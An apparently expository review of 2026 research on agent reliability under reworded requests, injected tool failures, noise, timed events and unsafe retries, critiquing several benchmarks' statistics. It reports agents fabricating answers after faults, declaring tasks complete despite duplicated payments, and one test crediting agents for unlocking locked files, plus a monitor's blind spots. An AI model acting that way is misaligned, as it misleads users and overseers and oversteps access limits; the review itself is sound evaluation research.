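Here $\varepsilon$ is the amount of rewording and $\lambda$ is the approximate share of tool calls that go wrong. At $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the tester swaps in synonyms, changes date formats and reorders the conditions. At $\varepsilon = 0.2$, the tester also adds irrelevant details, corrections and paraphrases.

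Two wordings count as equivalent if the same end state satisfies both. In one task, the agent must book Bob the cheapest flight from London to Paris on 5 January, and the database contains one flight at 500 and another at 300. However the request is phrased, Bob has to end up on the 300 flight. The method depends on careful rewording, because if a paraphrase drops the word "cheapest", an agent that books the 500 flight has done nothing wrong.

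For the tools, Gupta uses fault injection, which means deliberately making a component fail to see how the system responds. Before each tool call, a random draw determines whether the injector interferes. At $\lambda = 0.2$, it interferes with 17.5% of calls. Half of these faults are timeouts or rate limits (refusals because the tool has received too many requests). These faults are explicit because the agent gets an error message. Others are implicit, such as out-of-date information that looks normal.

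Gupta tested Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o, both old models by the standards of late 2026, on 20 tasks in scheduling, travel, customer support and online shopping, with two runs per setting. Gemini's success rate fell from 96.9% with the original wording to 88.1% at $\varepsilon = 0.2$, and GPT-4o's fell from 95.0% to 88.8%.

Each model ran in two harnesses. ReAct alternates between reasoning and tool calls, and Reflexion adds a step in which the model reflects on its failures. With Gemini, rewording reduced ReAct's success rate from 97.5% to 90.0% and Reflexion's from 96.3% to 86.3%. ReAct also recovered from 38 of 47 faults (80.9%), compared with 35 of 52 (67.3%) for Reflexion. Gupta concludes that simpler agents are more robust. This may be true, but judging by the design, each success rate comes from 80 runs, so the gap after rewording is three runs. The recovery rates differ by 13.6 points,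 with a 95% margin of error of about 17 points either way, even assuming the faults are independent.

Several of the paper's broader claims don't match its own figures.

| Claim in ReliabilityBench | Figures in ReliabilityBench |
|---|---|
| Single-run success rates overestimate reliability by 20% to 40% | Across the four domains, pass^2 is 0 to 12.5 points below the single-run rate, an overestimate of at most 17% |
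| Faults cause a steeper decline than rewording | The declines are the same: 7.5 points for ReAct and 10.0 for Reflexion |
| Mixing several types of fault partly cancels their effects | 77 of 80 runs succeeded with mixed faults and 75 of 80 with rate limits alone |
| An agent with a benchmark score of 90% will manage 70% to 80% in production | The worst combination of rewording and faults reduced 96.9% to 84.0%, which would turn 90% into about 78% |

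The first claim might hold over eight runs, but Gupta tested only two runs. Nobody measured performance in production to support the last claim, and the 84.0% comes from a test in which about one tool call in six went wrong.

Random injection also leaves many runs without a fault. Scheduling tasks took an average of 2.1 tool calls, so at a fault rate of 17.5%, the chance of meeting no fault is roughly $0.825^{2.1}$, or 67%. For travel tasks, with 5.4 calls, it is about 35%. The success rate "under faults" therefore includes runs that had none. To interpret it, a tester needs to record exposure, meaning whether the agent met a fault. Some later tests put faults at chosen points for this reason.

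### Random rejections on longer tasks

Exposure is almost certain in longer tasks. *AgentCE-Bench* (Yang, Song and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on filling gaps in a timetable or a similar grid. Each gap has 25 candidates, and the choices must also satisfy rules for the whole grid, such as a limit on the total price.

In one experiment, Yang and colleagues rejected each tool call at random with probability 0, 0.1 or 0.3. They tested only Qwen3.5-122B, which averages 156 steps per task when nothing fails. Even a rejection rate of 0.1 noticeably lowered its scores, and 0.3 lowered them further.

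An agent could overcome these faults by repeating each rejected call until it succeeds. If each attempt fails independently with probability $p$, a call needs $1/(1-p)$ attempts on average, which is 1.11 at $p = 0.1$ and 1.43 at $p = 0.3$. A 156-step task would then take about 173 or 223 steps, well below the limit of 600. The drop therefore probably came from how the model responded to the rejections, unless rejected calls counted towards the agent's query limit.

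Yang and colleagues also say that performance fell most on longer and harder tasks. But they tested only course timetables, and the standard set has just one timetable for each of the 54 combinations of length and difficulty. They published the results as a heat map without totals, so the size of the overall drop is unclear.

### Noise from users and noise from tools

In *AgentNoiseBench*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared noise from users with noise from tools. User noise includes vague or contradictory instructions, irrelevant details and changes of topic. Tool noise includes failed calls, missing data and false or misleading results. The researchers took these categories from logs of real interactions, then used a language model to generate the noise.

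They tuned that model's instructions $\theta$ to do as much damage as possible to a strong reference agent while leaving the task solvable:

$$\theta^* = \arg\max_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{deg}}(A_{\text{ref}}, \mathcal{G}(x;\theta)) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{I}_{\text{solvable}}(\mathcal{G}(x;\theta)) = 1$$

$\mathcal{G}$ turns a user message or tool result $x$ into a noisy version, and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{deg}}$ measures how much worse the reference agent $A_{\text{ref}}$ performs on the noisy version. The researchers then used the same instructions for every model, and accuracy fell by an average of 20.8%. Because they tuned the noise to be harmful, this is not an estimate of how much ordinary mistakes and outages would lower accuracy.

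The table gives success rates on two benchmarks for agents that talk to users, τ²-bench (a successor to τ-bench) and VitaBench. The averages cover all 25 model configurations in the paper's results.

| | Original | User noise | Tool noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench, average | 64% | 56% | 42% |
| τ²-bench, GPT-5.2 | 81% | 72% | 61% |
| VitaBench, average | 41% | 33% | 32% |
| VitaBench, GPT-5.2 | 53% | 45% | 45% |

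Wang and colleagues conclude that agents are more sensitive to tool noise than to user noise across models and scenarios. They suggest that a model can often guess what a confused user means, but has no other source of facts when a tool gives it bad data. The explanation fits the results on τ²-bench, where tool noise lowered scores by three times as many points on average. On VitaBench the two lowered scores by almost the same amount, and five configurations did worse with user noise. There is also no common scale for comparing a contradictory customer with a failed tool, so the result depends on how severe the tester makes each one.

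The paper's results mostly contradict its claim that models with "thinking" switched on tend to be less robust than those without it, because they build elaborate arguments around the noise. Under tool noise, the thinking models kept 69% of their original success rate on τ²-bench and 80% on VitaBench, compared with 62% and 74% for the others. They kept a smaller share only on question-answering tasks that required searching, at 78% compared with 82%. The two groups contain different models, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 appears in both, and on τ²-bench it kept 78% with thinking and 68% without.

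In a further experiment, noise in the middle of a task did the most damage for most of the models. Wang and colleagues suggest that agents are cautious at the start, confident enough to accept bad information in the middle, and left with few choices at the end.

They also propose a stricter score that counts a success only if noise did not mislead the agent at any step. This identifies agents that reached the right result by luck. But it also gives zero to an agent that follows a false result, notices the mistake and corrects it, so it is a poor measure of recovery.

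### Gaia2: events that don't wait for the agent

Unlike the tests so far, the platform in *ARE* (2025) lets the environment change on its own while the agent is thinking. A tester can schedule events, such as a tool call or an incoming email, for a fixed time or for some time after another event. The harness notifies the agent of some events before its next step, but the agent sees other changes only if it looks for them. The simulated clock keeps running as the model generates text, so the situation may change before a slow model acts.

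*Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) uses the platform to simulate a phone with 12 apps and 800 scenarios. In one "adaptability" scenario, the user wants to view a property with a friend, Kaida, and asks the agent to update the calendar if she suggests another property or time. Her reply is the event the agent must adapt to. In a "time" scenario, the agent must message some colleagues and order a cab if nobody answers within three minutes. A "noise" set adds random tool failures, changes to how tools must be called and irrelevant events such as spam.

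A program checks every action that changes something against the required changes, but doesn't limit how much the agent reads. On 450 runs labelled by people, its verdicts matched the labels 98% of the time, compared with 72% for a language model acting as judge. The table shows success rates for some of the models, all from 2025. "Execution" scenarios require a long series of changes and don't emphasise events or deadlines.

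| Model | Execution | Adaptability | Time | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 31.9% | 19.2% | 5.2% | 13.1% |
| GPT-5, low | 52.7% | 30.2% | 2.3% | 28.3% |
| GPT-5, high | 69.2% | 40.4% | 0.0% | 35.4% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 57.9% | 38.1% | 8.1% | 27.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 39.2% | 17.5% | 7.3% | 20.4% |
| Kimi K2 | 34.2% | 24.0% | 0.8% | 18.8% |

More reasoning made GPT-5 better at everything in the table except meeting deadlines. To find out why, Froger and colleagues repeated the time scenarios without counting the time models spent generating text. GPT-5's score at high effort rose from 0.0% to 34.4%, and Claude 4 Sonnet's rose from 8.1% to 26.7%. GPT-5 could therefore do many of these tasks, but too slowly. Some scenarios also require several actions within a short period, which is difficult in a harness that allows one tool call per step.

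The gap between execution and adaptability is harder to interpret because the scenarios are different. GPT-5's 28.8-point gap therefore doesn't isolate the effect of a changing environment. A cleaner test would run each adaptability scenario with and without the change, such as Kaida's reply. In Kaida's scenario, the user also warns the agent that the change might happen. The scenario usefully tests whether the agent watches for the change and responds correctly, but the reply is hardly an unexpected obstacle.

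The noise set is closer to a controlled comparison because it adds disturbances to existing scenarios from a smaller version of the benchmark. If that version mixes the five core categories evenly, GPT-5's comparable average without noise is about 48%, so the noise lowered its score by roughly 13 points.

The timing of an event can matter even more to an agent that operates a phone by tapping the screen. If a permission dialog opens after the agent looks at the screen but before it taps, a tap meant for another button could grant the permission. A test that always opens the dialog before the agent looks would miss this failure.

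### WildGrid: several changes on a schedule

*From Task Solving to Robust Real-World Adaptation in LLM Agents* (Pezeshkpour and Hruschka, 2026) also uses a gridworld, but with language models as players. In its game, WildGrid, the agent must collect three key fragments and leave through a door. The agent sees only the 5-by-5 area around it, sometimes with errors. It can use energy to look further, reveal hidden cells or try "rule tiles", which may turn into a key, a hazard or nothing.

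The main tests change the world on a fixed schedule. Every 25 steps, the "weather" can change how reliably actions work and how much energy they use. Every 50 steps, the game suddenly returns the agent to a landmark. At step 100, the agent's own abilities change; for example, its moves may fail more often. Hazards can also spread at any step. The agent is told in its instructions that the world may change, and some changes appear in its event log as they happen, so the game mainly tests how an agent adapts to changes and only partly whether it can detect them.

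The table shows the percentage of games won, with the average number of steps in those wins in brackets. Each percentage comes from 50 games.

| Model | 6×6 grid | 8×8 grid | 10×10 grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 48% (35) | 40% (51) | 26% (85) |
| GPT-5 mini | 34% (23) | 22% (32) | 30% (42) |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 50% (43) | 28% (37) | 38% (73) |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 48% (31) | 42% (55) | 32% (53) |
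| Qwen3-235B | 2% (110) | 0% | 0% |

Pezeshkpour and Hruschka emphasise that the rankings are unstable. Gemini 3 Pro does best on the small and large grids, but Flash does best on the medium one. They attribute this to differences in how well each model's strategy suits the conditions. Chance could explain much of it. For a success rate $p$ measured over $n$ independent games, the approximate 95% margin is

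$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} = 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{50}} \approx 0.139$$

or about 14 points either way at $p = 0.5$. The margin for the difference between two such models is about 20 points, although a paired analysis could narrow it if both played the same maps. GPT-5.2 and the two Gemini models are never more than 14 points apart on any grid. Over all 150 games, they won 38%, 39% and 41%, so the results don't establish any order among them. GPT-5 mini, at 29%, is probably weaker, and Qwen3 clearly is.

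Many of the wins also came before most of the scheduled changes. GPT-5 mini's wins on the small grid took 23 steps on average, so a typical win ended before the first weather change. Apart from Qwen3's single win, the average was below 100 steps in every case, and many winning agents probably never experienced the change in their own abilities. Larger grids take longer and so expose agents to more changes, which makes it hard to separate the effect of the changes from the effect of the extra distance.

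The highest possible score is unknown too. By default, a map contains two key fragments and two rule tiles, but the agent needs three fragments, so the third has to come from a rule tile or a hidden cell. When energy is plentiful, each rule tile produces a key half the time, so in a quarter of games neither tile would produce one. The researchers describe the games as solvable but report no results for people or for an ideal player, so a score of 50% could be closer to the maximum than it looks.

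The main table has no baseline without the disturbances. The researchers also ran separate tests with all but one disturbance switched off. Surprisingly, GPT-5.2 won nearly every game when the agent was teleported every ten steps, perhaps because this helped it explore, and moderate errors in what it saw also seemed to help. But each point in these tests comes from only five games, and even five wins out of five are compatible with a true success rate of 48%.

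## Tool failures placed at chosen points, 2026

Random faults make agents hard to compare because the agents don't all meet the same ones. Suppose a tester makes 17.5% of tool calls go wrong, as in the ReliabilityBench runs. An agent that finishes a task in three calls meets at least one fault in about 44% of runs. A more careful agent that makes eight calls because it checks its work meets at least one in about 79%. Even if both handle faults equally well, the careful agent will score lower.

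The right response also depends on which tool fails. If a weather service fails and two other tools offer forecasts, the agent should use one of them. If the only tool that can send an email fails permanently, the agent should stop and tell the user. *Bench2Robust* (2026), a framework for adding tool failures to existing benchmarks, likewise objects that a test with random failures doesn't specify what recovery each run requires.

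*When Tools Fail* (Zhu, Ma and colleagues, June 2026) presented ToolMaze, a benchmark that specifies before the run which step will fail, what false response the tool will return, and which reactions are acceptable.

### Listing every route in advance

ToolMaze has 270 simulated tools modelled on real online services. Some fetch information, some transform it (for example, by converting a temperature), and some take actions such as sending an email or booking a flight. Each tool takes its answers from a fixed table, so the same call normally gets the same result.

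To build each task, Zhu and colleagues have a language model pick tools and connect them in a dependency graph like those in AgentEscapeBench. Automatic checks reject graphs with loops or connections that make no sense, such as passing weather data to a stock-price tool. The researchers have already grouped tools and short sequences of tools that do the same job, so a program can list every valid route through the graph. A language model then writes the user's request. Another model tries to reconstruct the graph from the request alone, and the researchers keep the task only if the two graphs match.

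The tasks come in four levels of complexity, with 100 tasks in each.

| Level | What the agent can replace | Average number of calls | Average number of valid routes |
|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | Nothing: the task is a single chain | 5.3 | 1 |
| C2 | One step, with another tool or a short sequence | 5.75 | 2 |
| C3 | One sequence of tools, with a different sequence | 6.66 | 2 |
| C4 | Several parts of a longer task | 11.0 | 6 |

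Zhu and colleagues describe C3 as a combinatorial space of recovery paths, but it has only two routes. C3 is harder than C2, probably because the agent has to replace several tools together.

Each task runs once without a fault and once with each of four faults, which makes 2,000 test cases. An explicit fault returns an error message, and an implicit one returns well-formed but wrong data. A transient fault affects only the first call to a tool, while a permanent one affects every call. For example, "Service Temporarily Unavailable" is an explicit transient fault, and "Tool Permanently Removed" is an explicit permanent one.

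For the implicit faults, a language model wrote data that anyone could recognise as wrong without consulting another source. Examples include a price of −$50, a list of two items with a stated total of ten, and a confirmed booking with no booking number.

Every model gets the same false response on a given task. Where several tools can do the same job, the fault affects whichever one the agent calls first and the others keep working, so an agent can't avoid the fault by happening to choose a different tool.

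### One task with all four faults

Zhu and colleagues show how different models handled a C1 task in which the tool that converts dates and times fails. Later steps depend on the conversion, and no other tool can do it.

| Fault | What the tool returns | Correct response | What an unsuccessful model did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit, transient | An error on the first call | Call it again and carry on | Called it once and gave up, leaving later steps undone |
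| Explicit, permanent | An error on every call | Stop and report the failure | Went on to call later tools |
| Implicit, transient | Wrong data on the first call | Notice, call it again and carry on | Accepted the wrong data and passed it on |
| Implicit, permanent | Wrong data on every call | Notice, stop and report the failure | Noticed, but still called a later tool |

Both permanent faults make the task impossible, so ToolMaze counts stopping as a success. If a second tool could convert the date, stopping would be a failure, even if the agent's report were equally honest. A tester must know all the valid routes to tell these cases apart.

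The model that detected the permanently wrong data and carried on anyway shows that detection isn't enough for recovery. An agent can also recover from a transient implicit fault without detecting it. *When Tools Silently Lie* (2026) points out that, for data-analysis agents, an ordinary retry can return clean data after a one-off corruption. An agent that happens to call the tool twice may use the second result without detecting that the first was wrong.

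### Success, recovery and cost

ToolMaze has three measures. Let $\mathcal{T}_m$ be the set of runs with fault type $m$. For each run $\tau$, $\mathbb{I}_{\text{succ}}(\tau)$ is 1 if the agent succeeded at the task and 0 if it didn't, and $\mathbb{I}_{\text{pert}}(\tau)$ is 1 if the agent met the fault. The task success rate is

$$\text{TSR}_m = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{T}_m|}\sum_{\tau \in \mathcal{T}_m} \mathbb{I}_{\text{succ}}(\tau)$$

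The recovery rate counts only exposed runs:

$$\text{PRR}_m = \frac{\sum_{\tau \in \mathcal{T}_m} \mathbb{I}_{\text{recov}}(\tau)\,\mathbb{I}_{\text{pert}}(\tau)}{\sum_{\tau \in \mathcal{T}_m} \mathbb{I}_{\text{pert}}(\tau)}$$

Here $\mathbb{I}_{\text{recov}}(\tau)$ is 1 if the agent responded to the fault as the case required, by retrying, switching to another route or stopping. An agent can recover from the fault and still fail the task because of a later mistake.

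Recovery cost measures wasted calls. Let $c(\tau)$ be the number of calls that the agent made from the first faulty response to the end, and $c^*(\tau)$ the smallest number that would have been enough. The cost of one exposed run is

$$C_{\text{rec}}(\tau) = 1 - \frac{c^*(\tau)}{\max\{c(\tau),\, c^*(\tau)\}}\,\mathbb{I}_{\text{succ}}(\tau)$$

An agent that succeeds in 8 calls where 4 would do has a cost of $1 - 4/8 = 0.5$. If it fails, $\mathbb{I}_{\text{succ}}$ is 0 and the cost is 1, however many calls it made. The average is

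$$\text{RC}_m = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{T}_m|}\sum_{\tau \in \mathcal{T}_m} \mathbb{I}_{\text{pert}}(\tau)\, C_{\text{rec}}(\tau)$$

This average includes runs in which the agent never reached the fault, and each of those counts as zero, the same as a perfect recovery. If 40 of 100 runs fail before the faulty step and the other 60 all fail at it, the average is 0.6, even though the agent never recovered.

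Under implicit permanent faults, with no warning in the prompt, Qwen3.5-397B recovered in 4.8% of exposed runs and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 7.1%. Yet Qwen had the lower average cost, 0.69 against 0.92. On the C1 tasks, the published rates are consistent with 80 exposed runs out of 100 for Qwen and 95 for Claude, so Qwen probably benefited from reaching the fault less often. Dividing total cost by the number of exposed runs, as is done for the recovery rate, would fix this.

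### Agents respond to errors more than to wrong data

Zhu and colleagues tested nine models, including GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6, giving each up to 25 steps per task. The table gives average recovery rates for runs in which the prompt warned the agent that tools might fail.

| | Explicit fault | Implicit fault | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transient | 81.4% | 27.7% | 53.75 points |
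| Permanent | 38.1% | 17.6% | 20.54 points |

The paper's headline figure, 37.15 points, is the average of the two gaps. The gap for permanent faults is smaller mainly because agents so often failed to recover even when they received an error message. For faults that a retry would fix, the gap between results with and without an error message was closer to 54 points. The designers made the wrong data recognisable by common sense, so subtler errors would probably be even harder to catch.

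Averaged over the models, success and recovery were highest at C2, where the agent could swap a single step, and fell at C3 and C4. They were also lower at C1, where the tasks are simplest but the failed step has no substitute. With the warning and an explicit permanent fault, Claude Sonnet 4.6 succeeded on 70% of C2 tasks, where it had to find a substitute, but only 21% of C1 tasks, where it had to stop.

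Without the warning, no model succeeded on more than 9% of C1 tasks with an explicit permanent fault. Agents that pressed on were partly following the standard prompt, which told them to complete every part of the request and didn't mention stopping, so the result isn't purely a failure of judgement.

### How much a warning helps

ToolMaze's second prompt warns the agent that tools may return unexpected data and tells it to check that values are reasonable and no fields are missing. It adds that other combinations of tools may work, and that the agent should stop and report if it can't complete a required step.

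With this prompt, Gemini 3.1 Pro's success rate under implicit transient faults rose from 6.75% to 43.25%. Each figure comes from 400 tasks, so the difference is far too large to be chance. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rose from 5.75% to 27.75%, but MiniMax-M2.7 barely changed (9.50% to 9.25%). Gemini could evidently detect much of the bad data but usually didn't check for it unless prompted. Even with the warning, its success rate remained well below the about 70% it achieved without faults.

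Part of the improvement on other faults came from the new prompt also revealing that stopping was an acceptable result. On C1 tasks with an explicit permanent fault, for example, Gemini's success rose from 9% to 60%. That hint can't explain the gain under transient faults, where stopping was wrong.

Kraishan (2026) found much smaller effects in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*. The study injected a single fault at a controlled point in each run and recorded whether the agent treated the result as a problem. Six models did so in 91.3% of runs with an explicit error and 58.8% of runs with a plausible wrong value. They also did so in 26.8% of runs with no injected fault, so some of the 58.8% may be false alarms that coincided with a fault. Asking the agent in the prompt to check each result did not change the detection rate.

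The two results may not conflict. Kraishan tested the extra line only on Claude Haiku 4.5, with and without thinking, and the line didn't list what to look for. Kraishan also used a different kind of wrong value, changing numbers by 20% to 60%, so a hotel bill of 200 might become a believable 280. A warning can help an agent spot an impossible price, but the agent needs a second source to catch a believable error.

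*AgentFaultBench* (Sachin Gupta, 2026; not the researcher behind ReliabilityBench) tested agents on files and issues in GitLab, a platform for software projects. It compared recovery advice with a neutral reminder, a control that ToolMaze lacks. In three comparisons, the advice changed the success rate by −8.33, 0.00 and +1.06 percentage points, though missing results leave the last two inconclusive. Revised guidance did better on six related tasks, where agents reached the correct final state in at least 161 of 192 runs, compared with 142 of 192 with neutral feedback. The wording of the advice therefore matters, and a tester who compares a warning with no message may credit the warning's content with an effect that any reminder would have had.

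### RetryRealistic: real files, false answers

*When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford, 2026) mainly measures whether an agent admits failure or invents a result, which ToolMaze's success rate doesn't distinguish. Its test, RetryRealistic, classifies each answer as correct, an honest failure or a fabrication. An honest failure reports that the data is unavailable or gives no result, and a fabrication asserts a wrong or unsupported result as fact. Because a fabrication looks like a finished job, its reader doesn't know to look elsewhere, as the reader of an honest failure would.

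The agents work with real files, SQLite databases, a local web server and a restricted command line, and the operating system enforces file permissions. They have eight tools, and each of the 30 tasks needs between two and seven tool calls. Every task specifies which call triggers the fault, and has a planned way around it and a known correct answer. Four models each attempted every task three times with each fault that could apply to it, for a total of 2,100 faulted runs.

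DeepSeek-V4 was correct in 67.6% of these runs and fabricated an answer in 5.5%. Claude Haiku 4.5 was correct in 62.9% and fabricated an answer in 19.0%. Success rates alone would have made the two models look similar, although Haiku fabricated answers more than three times as often. Of the two older Llama 3.1 models, the 70-billion-parameter version was correct in 33.0% of runs and fabricated an answer in 18.7%, and the 8-billion-parameter version was correct in 18.9% and fabricated an answer in 25.9%.

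The outcomes also varied greatly across the nine faults. The table combines all four models and includes some runs in which the fault never fired.

| Fault | If the agent retries | Correct | Fabrication | Honest failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truncated data | Truncated again | 39.5% | 38.3% | 22.2% |
| Malformed output | Same corruption | 55.6% | 16.4% | 28.1% |
| Permission denied | Fails again | 6.6% | 15.3% | 78.1% |
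| Timeout | Works half the time | 60.0% | 14.7% | 25.3% |
| Network error | Works half the time | 58.3% | 13.9% | 27.8% |
| Login required | Fails again | 33.3% | 13.2% | 53.4% |
| Program ends with an error | Fails again | 55.6% | 11.1% | 33.3% |
| Not found | Fails again | 58.6% | 11.1% | 30.3% |
| Database locked | Works half the time | 55.3% | 6.1% | 38.6% |

Truncated data is dangerous because the tool call appears to succeed. In one run, a tool returned only half the rows of a sales table, with no indication that any were missing. The agent correctly added up the rows it received, but reported the sum, $32,000, as total revenue. The true total was $48,750. An agent that can't open the file at all has no numbers to add up and usually reports the problem, though it can still invent figures.

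Kaynar and colleagues use the term "silent ingestion" for cases where the agent accepts faulty data when it first receives them and bases its answer on them. In 554 of the 609 runs where a fault returned degraded data, the agent repeated the faulted call at most once.

They also report that agents fabricated in 7.0% of runs when they retried a failing call three or more times, compared with 20.7% when they retried it at most once. This does not show that retrying makes agents less likely to fabricate, because the count covers only calls that visibly failed. Truncated data produces no visible failure, so runs with truncated data fall into the low-retry group whatever the agent does. When a tool refused access, the fabrication rate stayed between 11% and 15% regardless of the number of retries.

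### Changing only the returned data

Different faults affected different tools and tasks, so the table alone can't prove that the returned data caused the fabrication. Kaynar and colleagues therefore kept the tool and the fault's timing and persistence the same, and varied only the data returned.

| Response to the call | Correct | Fabrication | Honest failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading partial data | 42.0% | 35.2% | 22.8% |
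| A valid but empty result | 55.6% | 19.8% | 24.7% |
| A statement that the data is unavailable | 60.5% | 16.0% | 23.5% |

This is good evidence that partial data causes fabrication. The effect was strongest in DeepSeek-V4, which fabricated in 25% of runs with partial data and in none with a refusal. The smaller Llama model fabricated only slightly more often with partial data (37%) than with a refusal (33%).

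However, the share of correct answers rose with the refusal, while the share of honest failures was almost the same in all three conditions. A clear refusal seems to have led agents to look for another source, and in this test they often found one.

The 78.1% rate of honest failure under "permission denied" must therefore have a further cause, probably that the locked files were hard to work around. The test blocked agents from changing a file's permissions. When the researchers lifted this block, DeepSeek's rate of correct answers on those tasks rose from 9.7% to 81.9%, while the smaller Llama model's reached only 4.2%. On a real system, someone may have locked the file on purpose.

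Kaynar and colleagues conclude that the type of fault affects fabrication more than the model does. In their data, the type of fault explains 6.1% of the variance in fabrication and the model explains 3.8%. The difference is modest and depends on which four models and nine faults they chose.

### Checking the answer against the tool output

Kaynar and colleagues also tested a Monitor, which combines a stronger language model with programmed checks. After an error appears, the stronger model reviews each step and may send the agent advice. When the agent submits an answer, a program checks whether the answer's main values appear in any tool output. If the answer is a total, count or average, the program recalculates it from the rows the agent retrieved. The stronger model then checks that the answer addresses the original question. If the answer fails a check, the agent gets one chance to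 revise it.

| | Correct | Fabrication | Honest failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| No Monitor | 45.6% | 17.3% | 37.1% |
| Full Monitor | 56.3% | 10.8% | 33.0% |
| Without the language model's check of the answer | 54.7% | 13.4% | 31.9% |

The improvement can't all be attributed to the final checks, because the agents in the full Monitor runs also had a stronger model advising them. Results were also mixed for Claude Haiku, whose fabrication fell by 6.9 points but whose share of correct answers fell by 5.7.

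The Monitor helped least with truncated data, the most damaging fault, lowering fabrication only from 38.3% to 32.1%. In the sales example, the program would find the same rows, recalculate the same $32,000 and accept the answer. Truncation also usually produced no error to start the step-by-step supervision, and the Monitor never intervened in 224 of 324 such runs. To catch the mistake, it would need information from outside the response, such as the number of rows in the full table.

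An instruction never to invent values had the same weakness. It reduced fabrication overall from 17.3% to 13.7% but left it at about 40% under truncated data, because an agent that treats the rows it has as complete has no cue to apply the instruction.

When Kaynar and colleagues removed the step of reasoning before acting, fabrication rose from 17.3% to 25.6%, although the share of correct answers hardly changed. Kraishan's results make it harder to conclude that reasoning helps in general. Reasoning models noticed problems 9.3 percentage points less often than their ordinary counterparts and changed their plan 10.4 points more often, with no clear difference in recovery. Kaynar and colleagues tested the same agents with and without reasoning, while Kraishan compared separately trained versions in two of the three model families, so the training may account for part of the difference.

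### When a retry does the damage

In both ToolMaze and RetryRealistic, an agent can retry a failed call without causing harm, which is a simplification for tools with side effects. ToolMaze lists "Gateway Timeout" among the transient errors after which an agent should retry, and its simulator doesn't execute the calls it makes fail. On a real service, a payment can go through without the confirmation arriving, and a retry then charges the customer twice.

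*RetryBench* (Liu, Liu and Lu, 2026) tests a single decision after a timeout. The agent has looked for the result of its request and found nothing. The request may have failed for good, may still be running, or may have finished without showing up yet. The table shows how many times the action ends up happening when the user wants it once.

| Agent's choice | Failed for good | Still running | Finished but not visible |
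|---|---|---|---|
| Retry with the original key | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Retry without that key | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Don't retry | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The key is an idempotency key, a label that the agent sends with a request. If the service receives a second request with the same label, it doesn't carry out the action again. (An operation is idempotent if repeating it has no further effect.) Liu and colleagues accept a retry only if such a key protects it or the evidence rules out every harmful possibility:

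$$\text{AdmitRetry}(a; o, c) = \text{ProtectedReplay}(a, c) \ \lor\ \forall w \in W(o,c)\,[\text{Terminal}(w) \land \text{EffectFree}(w)]$$

$a$ is the proposed retry, $o$ is what the agent has observed, and $c$ is what the service guarantees. $W(o,c)$ is the set of situations consistent with both $o$ and $c$. The second condition requires that the original request has ended without doing anything in all of these situations. An unprotected retry that happens to cause no duplicate still counts as a mistake, because the agent couldn't have known that it wouldn't cause one.

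Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, proves that checking the records before resending a request can't always work. Suppose a payment without a key times out. If the request was lost, an agent can complete the task only by sending it again, say within time $T$. But the request may only be slow, arriving after a delay $\delta > T + \lambda$, where $\lambda$ is how long a new payment takes to appear in the records. Until it resends the payment, the agent can't distinguish this case from a lost request, so it resends and the customer pays twice. Waiting solves the problem only if the agent knows the longest possible delay.

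Li tested nine models on simulated services for billing, email, deployment and similar work. Each instruction ended by asking that every action happen exactly once. When the action had gone through and only the confirmation was lost, the six strongest models duplicated it in 0.5% of runs, because they checked the records and saw that it had gone through. When the request was still on its way, they duplicated it in 56% of runs. GPT-6 Astra did so in 25% of these runs and Claude Opus 5.5 in 68%.

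The slow requests took 90 seconds to arrive, and in all 123 runs where an agent waited at least a minute before resending, the agent still created a duplicate. Almost all of these agents were using records that updated late, and they had timed their wait from the error message instead of from when the request would take effect, which was unknown.

Some of the best results came when agents had no records to check. The strongest models duplicated 13% of actions in these cases, compared with 28% when they could consult up-to-date records. When they couldn't check, they usually asked the simulated human operator, who could find out what had happened. A search that finds nothing can evidently give an agent false confidence.

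As with truncated data, users would rarely learn of the mistake from the agent, which reported the task as completed in 90% of the runs with a duplicate. When Li let every action accept an idempotency key, agents supplied one in 98% of runs with a fault, and the duplicate rate fell from 28% to 4%. The remaining duplicates came from agents that had sent the first request without a key or changed the key when they retried. But when Liu and colleagues showed GPT-5.6 Luna the valid key alongside an invalid one, the invalid key's label affected how often the model retried with the valid key. It did so in 39 of 40 decisions when the label was "Alternative key string", but in only 10 of 40 when it was "Candidate recovery key".

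An idempotency key prevents a payment from being made twice, but it doesn't show whether the first attempt went through. *Idempotency Is Not Recovery* (Xu, November 2026) treats these as separate problems. Xu tested the software that carries out a model's tool calls, using 96 recorded model responses instead of live agents. The full version of this software records each action before sending it, and the receiving system rejects repeats. After a crash, the software queries that system to find out what happened, which Xu calls reconciliation.

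In 200 tests with crashes or repeated requests, three simpler versions each duplicated an action 117 times, while the full version never did. When Xu switched off only the reconciliation, there were still no duplicates. But in all 100 tests where the software crashed just after the action, it could no longer determine whether the action had taken place, so an agent in that position can't truthfully tell a customer whether the booking exists.

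The duplicate counts somewhat overstate the harm. In a follow-up test with lost or delayed responses, 17 of every 33 duplicates were repeated updates to a support ticket, which can leave the ticket the same as a single update would. Another way to make a retry safe is to accept a change only if the case still has its earlier status. The receiving system did this for changes to a case's status, so they never happened twice, even in the simpler versions.

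Xu's study doesn't measure how often agents would make these mistakes, so Li's live runs are needed too. It is a single-author preprint with 24 constructed cases, no peer review and no public data. The full version handled about a seventh as many actions per second as the simplest one. When Xu made it fail to save its evidence, it left 75 of 100 actions unresolved instead of marking them complete. Xu argues that developers should decide explicitly whether their software should stop or proceed in that situation.

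## Obstacles the agent should not push through, 2026

Tests of recovery from tool failures mostly reward getting the answer despite the failure. One version of RetryRealistic gave credit for answers that agents got by unlocking a file, though doing that in an office could be a serious breach. These tests reward stopping only when no working tool can do the job, as in ToolMaze.

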